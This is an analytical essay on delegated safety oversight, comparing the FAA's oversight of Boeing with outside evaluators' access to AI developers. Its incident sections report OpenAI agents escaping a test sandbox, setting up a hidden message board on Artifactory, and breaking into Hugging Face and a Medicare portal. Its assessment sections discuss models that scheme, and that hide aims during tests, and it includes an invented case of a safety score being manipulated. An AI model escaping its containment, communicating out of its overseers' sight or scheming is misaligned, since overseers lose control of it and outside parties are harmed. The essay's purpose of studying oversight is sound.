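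For delegation, the findings on retaliation matter more. The panel thought the 2021 reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to punish unit members, but that managers could still do so, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. Some members said their managers had behaved differently, or moved them to other work, after they raised concerns. A law against threats and harassment can easily miss such penalties, and individual cases are difficult to prove because a manager can usually give another reason for a reassignment.

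The panel's evidence was strongest where several kinds of source agreed. Engineering members said in interviews that they still answered to their old supervisors, and none of the written procedures the panel reviewed described how work was done under the new structure. Either source alone might have been misleading, since a few interviewees can be unrepresentative and manuals out of date. Together they make it likely that the reorganisation had not yet been fully put into practice.

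Small details in the documents also helped. Boeing measured its safety training by counting the people who had completed it, without testing what they had learned. Product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses in 2022. During the review, Boeing also changed a sentence in its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The change may mean nothing, but the new wording is harder to hold a company to.

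The panel also criticised the FAA. Agency staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who refuses to sign risks their career, and the refusal achieves nothing if Boeing can get a more senior official to overrule it. Members therefore need to know that the regulator will support them when they refuse.

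The inquiry had serious limits, and Boeing controlled some of them. Panel members signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA. The agreements barred them from using assistants to work through the documents and from publishing proprietary information, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Every request went through two contacts at Boeing, and the company also arranged the interviews, so it was well placed to know what interested the panel. Some interviewees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand. An employee who already feared retaliation could easily take such a briefing as a warning to be careful, even if the lawyers only explained what was confidential.

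Other limits came from the panel's own choices. It developed its criteria for evaluating interviewees' answers after the interviews, when members had already formed impressions of the answers. It usually wrote that "some" or "many" employees held a view and published no figure to compare with the 39% from 2016, so readers cannot tell whether undue pressure had become less common. In January 2024, while the panel was still working, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the members acknowledged that public quality problems at Boeing had amplified their concerns.

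Lawyers and company contacts would tend to make staff more guarded, so any complaints they still made deserve weight, but an absence of complaints would prove little. The panel's findings can support the claim that retaliation remained possible at Boeing, but not an estimate of how common it was.

In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, published in September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations. Boeing was responsible for 44, the FAA for seven, and they shared the other two.

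### Enforcement and the return of delegated work

The FAA (2025) has alleged a case of undue pressure from about the time the panel was working. On 12 September 2025 it proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most of the violations concerned quality control, but in one case a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already found did not comply with the standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The fines are only proposed, so this remains the FAA's account, but it fits the panel's view that the reorganisation had not fully protected unit members.

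The FAA proposed the fines about a year and a half after the last of these violations. A unit member who resists pressure from managers may have to keep working with them for most of that time. Fines can deter a company, but the member also needs someone at the FAA who can step in the same day.

The FAA also used renewal as a form of control. In May 2022 it extended Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five because it wanted to assess improvements Boeing had not finished. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) quoted that reason in a letter and urged the agency to settle several concerns before renewing again. In May 2025 the FAA granted another three years. According to Air Freight News, the agency said it had monitored specific criteria and seen "improvements in most areas".

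A short renewal sets a date by which the company has to show progress, without the disruption of ending the arrangement. It puts less pressure on the company if the regulator renews regardless of progress. "Most areas" implies that some had not improved, and an outsider would want to know whether protection from retaliation was one of them.

The FAA also took back one task completely. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. FAA inspectors issued them instead. Two weeks after proposing the fines of September 2025, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some aircraft from 29 September, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025).

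If Boeing's staff were passing aircraft that the FAA's inspectors would have stopped, the quality findings should have differed between Boeing's weeks and the FAA's. After eight months the findings were comparable, and the FAA (2026) returned the task in full to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026.

This is better evidence than a promise or a new organisation chart, because both sets of inspectors worked on the same kinds of aircraft in the same months. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was watching. Each side also inspected for only about 17 weeks over the eight months, which may be too short to include a delivery crisis, when pressure is most likely.

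The comparison also covers only the last stage of production. An airworthiness inspection checks whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The fatal fault in the MAX was in its design, so even a perfect inspector would have approved both aircraft that crashed. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether unit members can now resist pressure over a design decision.

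### Developers that rate their own models

AI developers make a similar judgement when they decide how dangerous a model is. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers new and more destructive ones. In each case the company wrote the threshold, interpreted the evidence and chose the safeguards.

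How far this counts as delegation depends on whether a public authority supervises the result. The European Union comes closest to delegation, since its AI Office receives the company's reasons and the Commission can check the model directly. Supervision is weaker in California, where the developer writes the framework it must follow. Under the White House Accord, supervision is private.

The staff who rate a model face much the same pressures as staff at Boeing did. An authority may also start to check less if several ratings turn out well, as the FAA did when it delegated most of its work on the MAX to Boeing before the plane had carried passengers.

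The ratings differ in how much checking they need. A Critical rating requires OpenAI to restrict its product, so a captured team would have tried to avoid it unless the test results left no choice. That makes the rating evidence that the safety function works. The evidence is only mild, because OpenAI can also use the rating to advertise a very capable model. The decision that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 spares Anthropic extra safeguards, so an overseer with time to check only one of the two should check Anthropic's, though the benefit to Anthropic is no reason to think the decision is wrong.

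AI developers also have no equivalent of the Boeing unit members who sign for the FAA, owe it a legal duty and have some protection from interference. In the invented release described earlier, the auditor had to work out who had removed the five solved tasks. Under a system like ODA, a named person would have certified the 46% to a public authority and had to explain the missing tasks. That person could also have told the authority directly if a launch manager had asked for a lower number.

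A board committee or an outside auditor could introduce part of this by agreement with the developer. It could require a named employee to sign each rating, and forbid anyone with a launch target from setting that employee's pay. The signatory would also need a duty to report every serious safety concern about the model, because Boeing's representatives withheld important facts when no rule required them to disclose them. These measures would lack the legal force of the FAA's system, and the MAX had signatories too, so the main benefit would be making pressure on signatories easier to see.

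AI safety also lacks a settled standard. A safety researcher can point only to the company's own threshold, which the company can revise, whereas a Boeing unit member can point to a regulation that Boeing did not write and cannot change. Still, outside rules would not solve everything. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX's certification complied with FAA regulations, and the House Committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. AI changes faster than aircraft do, so a detailed rulebook would probably miss new dangers even more often. A regulator could set the minimum tests and specify who may change a threshold, while leaving signatories free to refuse a model that passes every test but still worries them.

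The alternating weeks would be hard to copy, because Boeing builds hundreds of nearly identical aircraft and a developer releases a few models that all differ. An overseer could instead have a team inside the company and a team outside it rate the same model, with neither seeing the other's result until both had finished. A single disagreement would prove little, but if the teams disagreed repeatedly and the inside team always gave the lower rating, the overseer would have reason to suspect capture.

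The largest difference between aviation and AI is that the FAA could take over issuing certificates when it lost confidence in Boeing. It had inspectors who knew how to do the work, and it did so on the MAX for six years. Even the FAA was short of people, and the Expert Panel heard that it was losing experienced staff who oversaw Boeing. Government institutes test some AI models, but none has the staff, computing power and routine access to take over rating every new model from a large developer.

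A regulator whose only choices are to accept a company's rating or block its product will usually accept a doubtful rating, which weakens supervision long before anything goes wrong. To have a credible third choice, such as taking over the rating, the regulator needs evaluators under contract, with enough computing power and a legal right to access the model, before it has a reason to use them. It should also have them take over an occasional rating from a developer that has done nothing wrong, since otherwise nobody will know whether they can do the work.

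## Arranging access inside an AI developer

Evaluators who might have to take over a developer's ratings need to know how the company works internally. Until recently, they mostly tested its models from outside. OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking ability, deception and other dangerous capabilities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting outside researchers work inside their companies. The terms these researchers agree to before they start determine how much they can learn and how much of it they can share.

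### The terms to settle first

An overseer without legal powers has most influence before it signs, when it can still refuse to take part. It should have written answers to six questions by then:

- Which systems and documents can the evaluators see? A short list of exclusions is better than a list of permitted items, since nobody can predict every document that will turn out to matter.
- Which employees can they talk to, and can they do so alone? An employee will be more careful if a manager is present or has to approve the meeting.
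- How long do they have, and can they come back to check that the company has repaired what they found?
- Who chooses the questions, and can the evaluators change them after finding something unexpected?
- Who can remove material from the published report, and on what grounds?
- Can the evaluators disclose that the company removed something, and say whether they agree?

Evaluators can easily underestimate how long they will need. Over the summer, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating inside OpenAI but took six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps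 in the data. If they had been limited to two days, they would have had to write their report without those transcripts.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stand by their findings and say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also worried that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and they acknowledged that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A right to publish does less to ensure candid reports when evaluators need the company's permission to return.

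The overseer should also settle who receives the unredacted report. Brundage and colleagues would give it to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. If only the executives who wanted the launch receive the full report, nobody with power over them will see the most serious findings.

### Three arrangements of 2026

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

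On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

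Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (making AI do what its developers intend). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can assess the company's safety practices and risk management as well as its models.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

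The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and an overseer should probably treat it that way.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed of the four. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names.

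| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July to August) | METR at Anthropic (October) | Four assessors at OpenAI (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what risk assessment staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Depends on the task; for Apollo, material on agreed claims, models and periods |
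| Staff | Some technical staff; evaluators had an escort on site | Employees encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues | For Apollo, employees whom OpenAI authorises |
| People and time | Two people, three weeks | Six people, no reported end date | For Apollo, six people, four months |
| Questions | Weaknesses in one monitoring system | METR's own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Agreed in advance; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
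| Publication | Broad public summary; 61-page report for OpenAI | No veto for Anthropic | For Apollo, two public reports |
| Redaction | OpenAI, for sensitive information | Anthropic, in narrowly defined categories | For Apollo's reports, OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disclosing redactions | Evaluators could not do so independently | METR can describe and dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
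| Sources | The Straits Times | CNA, UA.News | Mowshowitz, UA.News |

On paper, METR has the best terms at Anthropic. But most of the public information about those terms comes from Anthropic, and their first serious test will come when METR wants to publish something that embarrasses the company. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviews are useful, but an evaluator reviewing a company's report starts from what the company chose to write about.

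OpenAI's terms on redaction improved between the summer and November. Under the summer terms, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary, so readers could not judge how much was missing. Under the November terms, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood's summary also appeared ten weeks after they had finished their work. It described the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, although OpenAI had been expanding the system during the test. An overseer should therefore agree on a publication date as well as a right to publish.

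A chief executive's promise is a poor guide to the terms the company later seeks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for an article in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, the talks with Anthropic had reportedly progressed. Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

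OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise.

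Slack messages matter more to someone overseeing the safety function than to someone testing a model. Code and training data show what the company built, but a message sent the evening before a launch may show who wanted to change a score and why, which people seldom record in formal documents.

### How much of the company an assessment covers

Apollo has organised its work at OpenAI around four claims. They concern subversion, which here means a model working covertly against its developers' intentions. Apollo will assess whether:

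- training gave the models no incentive for subversion;
- strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, fail to produce it;
- the models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

In the first of two stages, OpenAI will provide models and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), training data, test results, records of interventions in training, and behaviour that its monitoring systems flagged. Apollo can also run its own tests and question researchers who know the background.

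Apollo Research had already argued for assessing the whole training process. Tests of a finished model may not detect scheming, in which a model hides aims that its developer did not intend, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. Evidence from training is harder for a model to fake. For example, if training repeatedly rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, an assessor might find this in the records even if the finished model passes every test.

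The claims make it fairly clear what Apollo is checking and what would prove OpenAI wrong, but they leave out most of what an overseer needs to know about the safety function. All four claims could be true at a company whose safety staff had no power to delay a release, because its models happened to behave well. One of them might be false at a company with excellent safety staff because they had found and reported a problem but not yet fixed it.

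Apollo's approach can still cover parts of the organisation. In its general proposal, Apollo includes a developer's response to warning signs among the things an assessor should examine. Records of interventions could show whether someone noticed a problem during training, how long the company took to respond, and whether it stopped the run. An overseer would learn something from these records about the authority of safety staff and their effect on decisions, but not about their pay or promotion.

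*Frontier AI Auditing* takes the whole company as the starting point for its assurance levels, which reflect how far the auditor has to trust the company's word. At the lower levels, though, auditors can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and look more broadly at risks across the company. At the higher levels, they would examine the full range of relevant systems and organisational processes. The access auditors should have, in proportion to the level they are trying to reach, includes governance records and interviews with staff.

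Governance and safety culture change more slowly than models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose reviewing governance and culture in depth from time to time, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically.

The levels are a proposal, and some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain from more demand for audits. But the levels help show how the 2026 arrangements differ. Apollo's access at OpenAI is deep but narrow, so its conclusions will mostly concern the models. METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to level 2 because it also covers incidents and safety practices.

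Earlier in the year, METR had tried assessing whole companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release something, which suits risks that begin with internal use. However, the developers had to approve which non-public information METR disclosed, so METR saw more of each company than it could freely describe.

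An overseer could combine Apollo's method with the broader scope of the assurance levels by writing claims about the safety function. For example:

- Safety staff had the final version of every model long enough to finish the tests they had planned.
- Nobody changed a threshold or a scoring rule after seeing a result without recording the reason.
- Nobody with a launch target set the pay of the person who signed the risk rating.
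- Safety staff can object to a release without damaging their careers.

An assessor could check the first three claims largely from access logs, document histories and personnel records. The assessor has to talk to people to check the claim about objections, because salary records might show an obvious punishment but not the fear of one.

### What employees say, and who has to confirm it

Apollo has accepted a rule that makes evidence from discussions with OpenAI employees difficult to use in public. As Mowshowitz quotes the rule, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

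A developer has some good reasons to want this rule. Employees can be wrong, especially about work outside their own team, and readers may take a casual remark for an official admission. People also reveal secrets more easily in conversation than in reviewed documents. An employee's published remark to an assessor could also help the other side in a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. The rule may even make some employees more open, since they know Apollo can't simply print what they tell it.

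The rule probably does little to weaken Apollo's four claims. If a researcher mentions that a model behaved strangely in training, Apollo can look for the behaviour in the records it already has and base its published finding on those records rather than on the conversation.

The rule does far more harm to evidence about pressure and fear. In the invented release described earlier, suppose a tester tells an assessor that the launch manager complained about the score on the morning someone removed the five solved tasks. The manager complained in person, or perhaps in a Slack message the assessor cannot read, so the assessor has no independent proof. The assessor can publish the tester's account only by asking the company to confirm that its own manager pressured the safety team.

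Asking may also expose the tester. If only three people heard the complaint, the company can easily guess who repeated it. A tester who understands this will probably say nothing, so the rule can keep evidence out of the assessor's private judgement as well as the public report.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wanted to complain about a manager would therefore have to let the company know first. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. These are real concessions, but both still go through the company.

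Under this rule, the expert panel in the 2024 Boeing review could still have published what it found in the company's documents. But its most important finding on retaliation relied on what employees said about their managers. Boeing could have kept those accounts out of the report by declining to attest to them, unless the panel had found the same thing in personnel records.

Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives readers some information, but how much depends on how often the company refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose a company declines to attest to one in ten harmless statements and seven in ten damaging ones. A refusal is then seven times as likely when the statement is damaging. If the refusal rate for harmless statements rises to six in ten because the company's lawyers have no time to check them, that ratio falls to about 1.2, and readers can learn almost nothing from a refusal.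 The assessor should therefore ask for a reason each time, and publish how many statements the company refused and on which subjects.

An overseer of the safety function should try to get the company a right of reply in place of attestation, so that it can contest false claims without being able to block true ones. The assessor could report, without names or quotations, that six of the fifteen safety staff interviewed had felt pressure to change a conclusion, and the company could respond in the same report. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, provided that they cannot unduly influence the conclusions.

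If the developer still insists on attestation, the overseer should limit the rule to publication. The board committee and any regulator with a legal right to the information should receive all the evidence from conversations, except details that must be removed to protect the employees. They can investigate further without first proving the point to the public.

### Small teams, narrow scope and trade secrets

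In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said METR's team at Anthropic was too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and to miss whatever they don't have time to read. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

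Six people are still many more than two, and if everyone works full time, Apollo will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with six in the summer pilot. A small team can also learn a lot from a random sample. If a tenth of a company's safety decisions have a serious fault, a random sample of 30 will include at least one faulty decision about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96), however large the company is.

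Random samples are bad at finding rare faults. If one of 300 decisions was faulty, a random sample of 30 would miss it nine times out of ten, and that decision might be the release that causes a disaster. A small team can therefore find bad habits more reliably than a single bad decision. It should sample routine decisions and read every file on the few most dangerous models. Both tasks require a complete list of decisions, which a developer may not keep or may not want to share.

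Adding people would not help much if the developer has already excluded the important questions. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees and are not confined to one specific job. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the arrangements well, but his recent dismissal also gives him reason to be critical. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers gain leverage over what evaluators report because evaluators depend on access that developers control.

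A fixed scope lets a small team finish, makes it easier to compare one year with the next, and stops the company from claiming afterwards that the evaluators asked the wrong question. OpenAI has left METR free to set its priorities within the chosen training run, but METR could not choose any run it liked. Apollo will report questions that it could not assess, but only if they fall near the agreed claims. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust their scope as issues emerge. A contract could allow for this by reserving a fifth of the evaluators' time for questions that the company has not seen in advance.

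Evaluators and researchers have also proposed terms. METR published its own the day before Anthropic's announcement, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that also asks for protection from retaliation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets out general principles for reporting AI evaluation results but notes that practice varies by evaluator. If several evaluators refused to accept terms below a common minimum, a developer would find it harder to choose the least demanding one.

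Developers object mainly that an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival or reveal them in a report. Better security can reduce the risk of theft. In the summer pilot, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. METR (2026) requires secure logins and approved devices for most of its services, and its researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical and bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar controls.

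Deciding what to publish is harder, because a trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, a change in a model's architecture might make its reasoning harder for people to read. The company would want to hide the design from competitors, while an overseer would want to know that staff could no longer monitor the model as well. Often the evaluators can publish the effect without describing the design. Anthropic's terms seem to allow this, since METR can describe the nature of a redaction and dispute it without revealing the content.

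It is reasonable to exempt legally privileged information from an overseer's access, but a company could bring lawyers into its discussions of risk and then withhold the records. The overseer should therefore ask for a list of the documents withheld as privileged, with their dates, authors and general subjects. If the list includes half the records of one release decision but hardly any from the others, the overseer should find out what was different about that release.

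Developers have also discussed having employees watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might protect a secret file, but should not sit in on interviews. The second restriction would be reasonable for an individual researcher but harmful if applied to a whole organisation. METR, for example, could not have accepted its agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few groups can do this work, and one that has seen inside two companies can more easily recognise when something one of them considers normal is not.

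## Tracing safety decisions through documents and disclosures

An evaluator with access to a developer's files can learn a lot by reconstructing a few past decisions in detail. A dated record of one real release shows who knew about a problem, when they knew, and whether it affected the decision, whereas employees asked how their company decides on a release tend to describe the official process. This work takes more patience than technical skill, so a regulator or a board committee can also do most of it.

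### Building the timeline

Three to five decisions are enough to start with. The developer can suggest some, because its staff know which were difficult, but the overseer should choose at least one that the developer did not suggest. If the developer chooses every case, the overseer will mostly see well-kept files. The overseer could draw a release at random from the full list, or pick an incident that someone outside the company made public.

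Before requesting documents, the overseer should list the records that ought to exist. Someone who reads the documents first will tend to judge them by what they contain and overlook what is missing. The developer's commitments help with this list. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. If such a document describes a review or an approval, there should be a dated record of it for each release, with a name on it.

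The overseer then collects drafts, minutes, messages, test logs and sign-offs, and puts them in chronological order. Version histories are more useful than finished documents because the software dates every change, whereas people can rewrite a final report once they know the outcome. Converting all times to one time zone also helps, since a difference of a few hours can make a warning appear to come after an approval it actually preceded.

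Finally, the overseer marks every concern anyone raised and notes who answered it, how long the answer took and what changed. A mistaken concern should change nothing, but the file should still contain a reason for rejecting it that the person who raised it could have read and disputed.

### The invented release, day by day

In the invented release described earlier, the safety team reported a score of 46% on a hacking test, just under the 50% threshold, after removing five tasks the model had solved. The auditor could not tell whether carelessness or undue pressure had led to the removal. Suppose the launch was on 20 March and the auditor now has the whole file.

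| Date | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The safety team plans to run 100 tasks and repeat any that crash | Test plan |
| 11 March | The team receives the final model | Access log |
| 12 March | Someone starts the risk assessment from the previous model's file, and its summary already puts the new model below the threshold | Version history |
| 13 March | A tester marks ten tasks whose solutions are on the internet | Task list |
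| 16 March | The tests end with 49 tasks solved and eight crashed | Test log |
| 17 March, 9.10 | The tester asks for three more days to repeat the crashed tasks | Memo |
| 17 March, 11.40 | The launch manager complains that 49% is too close to 50% | Message |
| 17 March, 15.00 | The head of safety removes five of the ten marked tasks, all of them solved | Version history |
| 18 March | "Eight tasks crashed, so the score may be too low" becomes "minor technical issues affected some tasks" | Drafts |
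| 19 March | The release committee approves the launch and notes no open concerns | Minutes |
| 20 March | The company releases the model | Release log |
| 22 March | The tester's memo reaches the committee | Email |

The launch manager and the tester both raised concerns on the morning of 17 March. The launch manager got a lower score in less than four hours, but the tester got no reply before the launch.

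The task list of 13 March is the most important record because the head of safety's team marked all ten tasks on it as having published solutions before anyone knew which ones the model would solve. She later removed only those that raised the score. Without the list, she could say that she had checked the solved tasks for published solutions and forgotten to check the ones the model failed. She may still have an explanation, such as having seen an incomplete copy, so the auditor should ask her before concluding anything.

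The summary written on 12 March is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often reuse old files, and a conclusion written before the tests end does no harm if somebody checks it against the results. The edit of 18 March did more damage because it left out a fact the committee needed, that the crashes could only have made the score too low.

The test plan called for repeating any crashed tasks, so the file should also contain either a second test log or a written decision to skip the repeat. It contains neither, so the auditor can't tell whether someone refused the tester's request or never read it.

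### Patterns across several decisions

The overseer can see some problems only by comparing several releases. Suppose the committee approved a launch with unfinished tests "for this release only", then did the same for four of the next five releases. The requirement no longer exists in practice, even though nobody decided to abolish it. NASA's shuttle waivers followed much the same pattern. The overseer should count the exceptions and check whether each had an end date and whether anyone reviewed it.

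A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as a badly designed test. The overseer should compare the date of the proposal with the results available at the time for models in training. A revision that safety staff proposed a year before any model came close to the threshold is not suspicious. If someone proposed it in the week after a model crossed the threshold, the overseer should ask whether the same argument would have persuaded people a week earlier. The overseer can also check whether any revision has ever made a threshold stricter.

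Softer wording in a final draft is sometimes right, because first drafts can exaggerate. The overseer can check whether new evidence came in between the two drafts. If a tester repeated the test and the problem went away, the softer wording is more accurate.

A timeline can mislead because warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. An alert that came before a disaster may have looked exactly like fifty others that weren't followed by one. The overseer should therefore also find out how often staff received similar warnings, and what they did about the ones that proved harmless.

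### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face was the first to announce the breach of its systems, so OpenAI did not choose this case for outsiders to study. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with enough dates to trace several of its decisions. Its agents had been taking a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages and that they had also turned into an improvised message board.

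Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Artifactory then crashed under the agents' activity, and on 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, repaired the weaknesses they had found, and told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July. By early 8 July agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

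According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board during the repairs of early July, or understand how much it mattered. Yet the responders had identified it eight days before those repairs began. The information OpenAI needed had therefore not reached the people in charge when it restarted the tests. An overseer would ask to see the record of the June alert, and ask who received it and who approved the restart. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause an activity, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that this was unclear in July.

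This looks more like negligence than capture. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wanted to protect a launch, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. But the account of these weeks is OpenAI's own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore starts on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June and the repairs.

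The advice of 27 June may also have been reasonable at the time. If the staff on call received dozens of such alerts a month and none had turned out to be serious, most competent people would have let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An outsider would need to know how many similar alerts staff received to judge whether they should have recognized this at the time.

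OpenAI did not prevent the breach, but it disclosed its involvement quickly. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July, informed Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July. Its first explanations gave little detail, and Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted them with Hugging Face's detailed account. OpenAI followed with a 37-page report on 26 August.

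OpenAI has also changed its default response to an alert. In June the test continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Now OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. An overseer can easily check this by drawing twenty alerts at random from the log and looking for a pause or a documented explanation within half an hour of each.

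### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that a minister released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

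The delay lasted 84 days in total. OpenAI's security team had not yet recorded the breach during the first 55 days, so that period is evidence about its monitoring. Better monitoring would not have shortened the remaining 29 days, because the team already knew about the breach. An overseer should assess the two periods separately, since different people are responsible for them and the remedies differ.

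OpenAI has apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He called its response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

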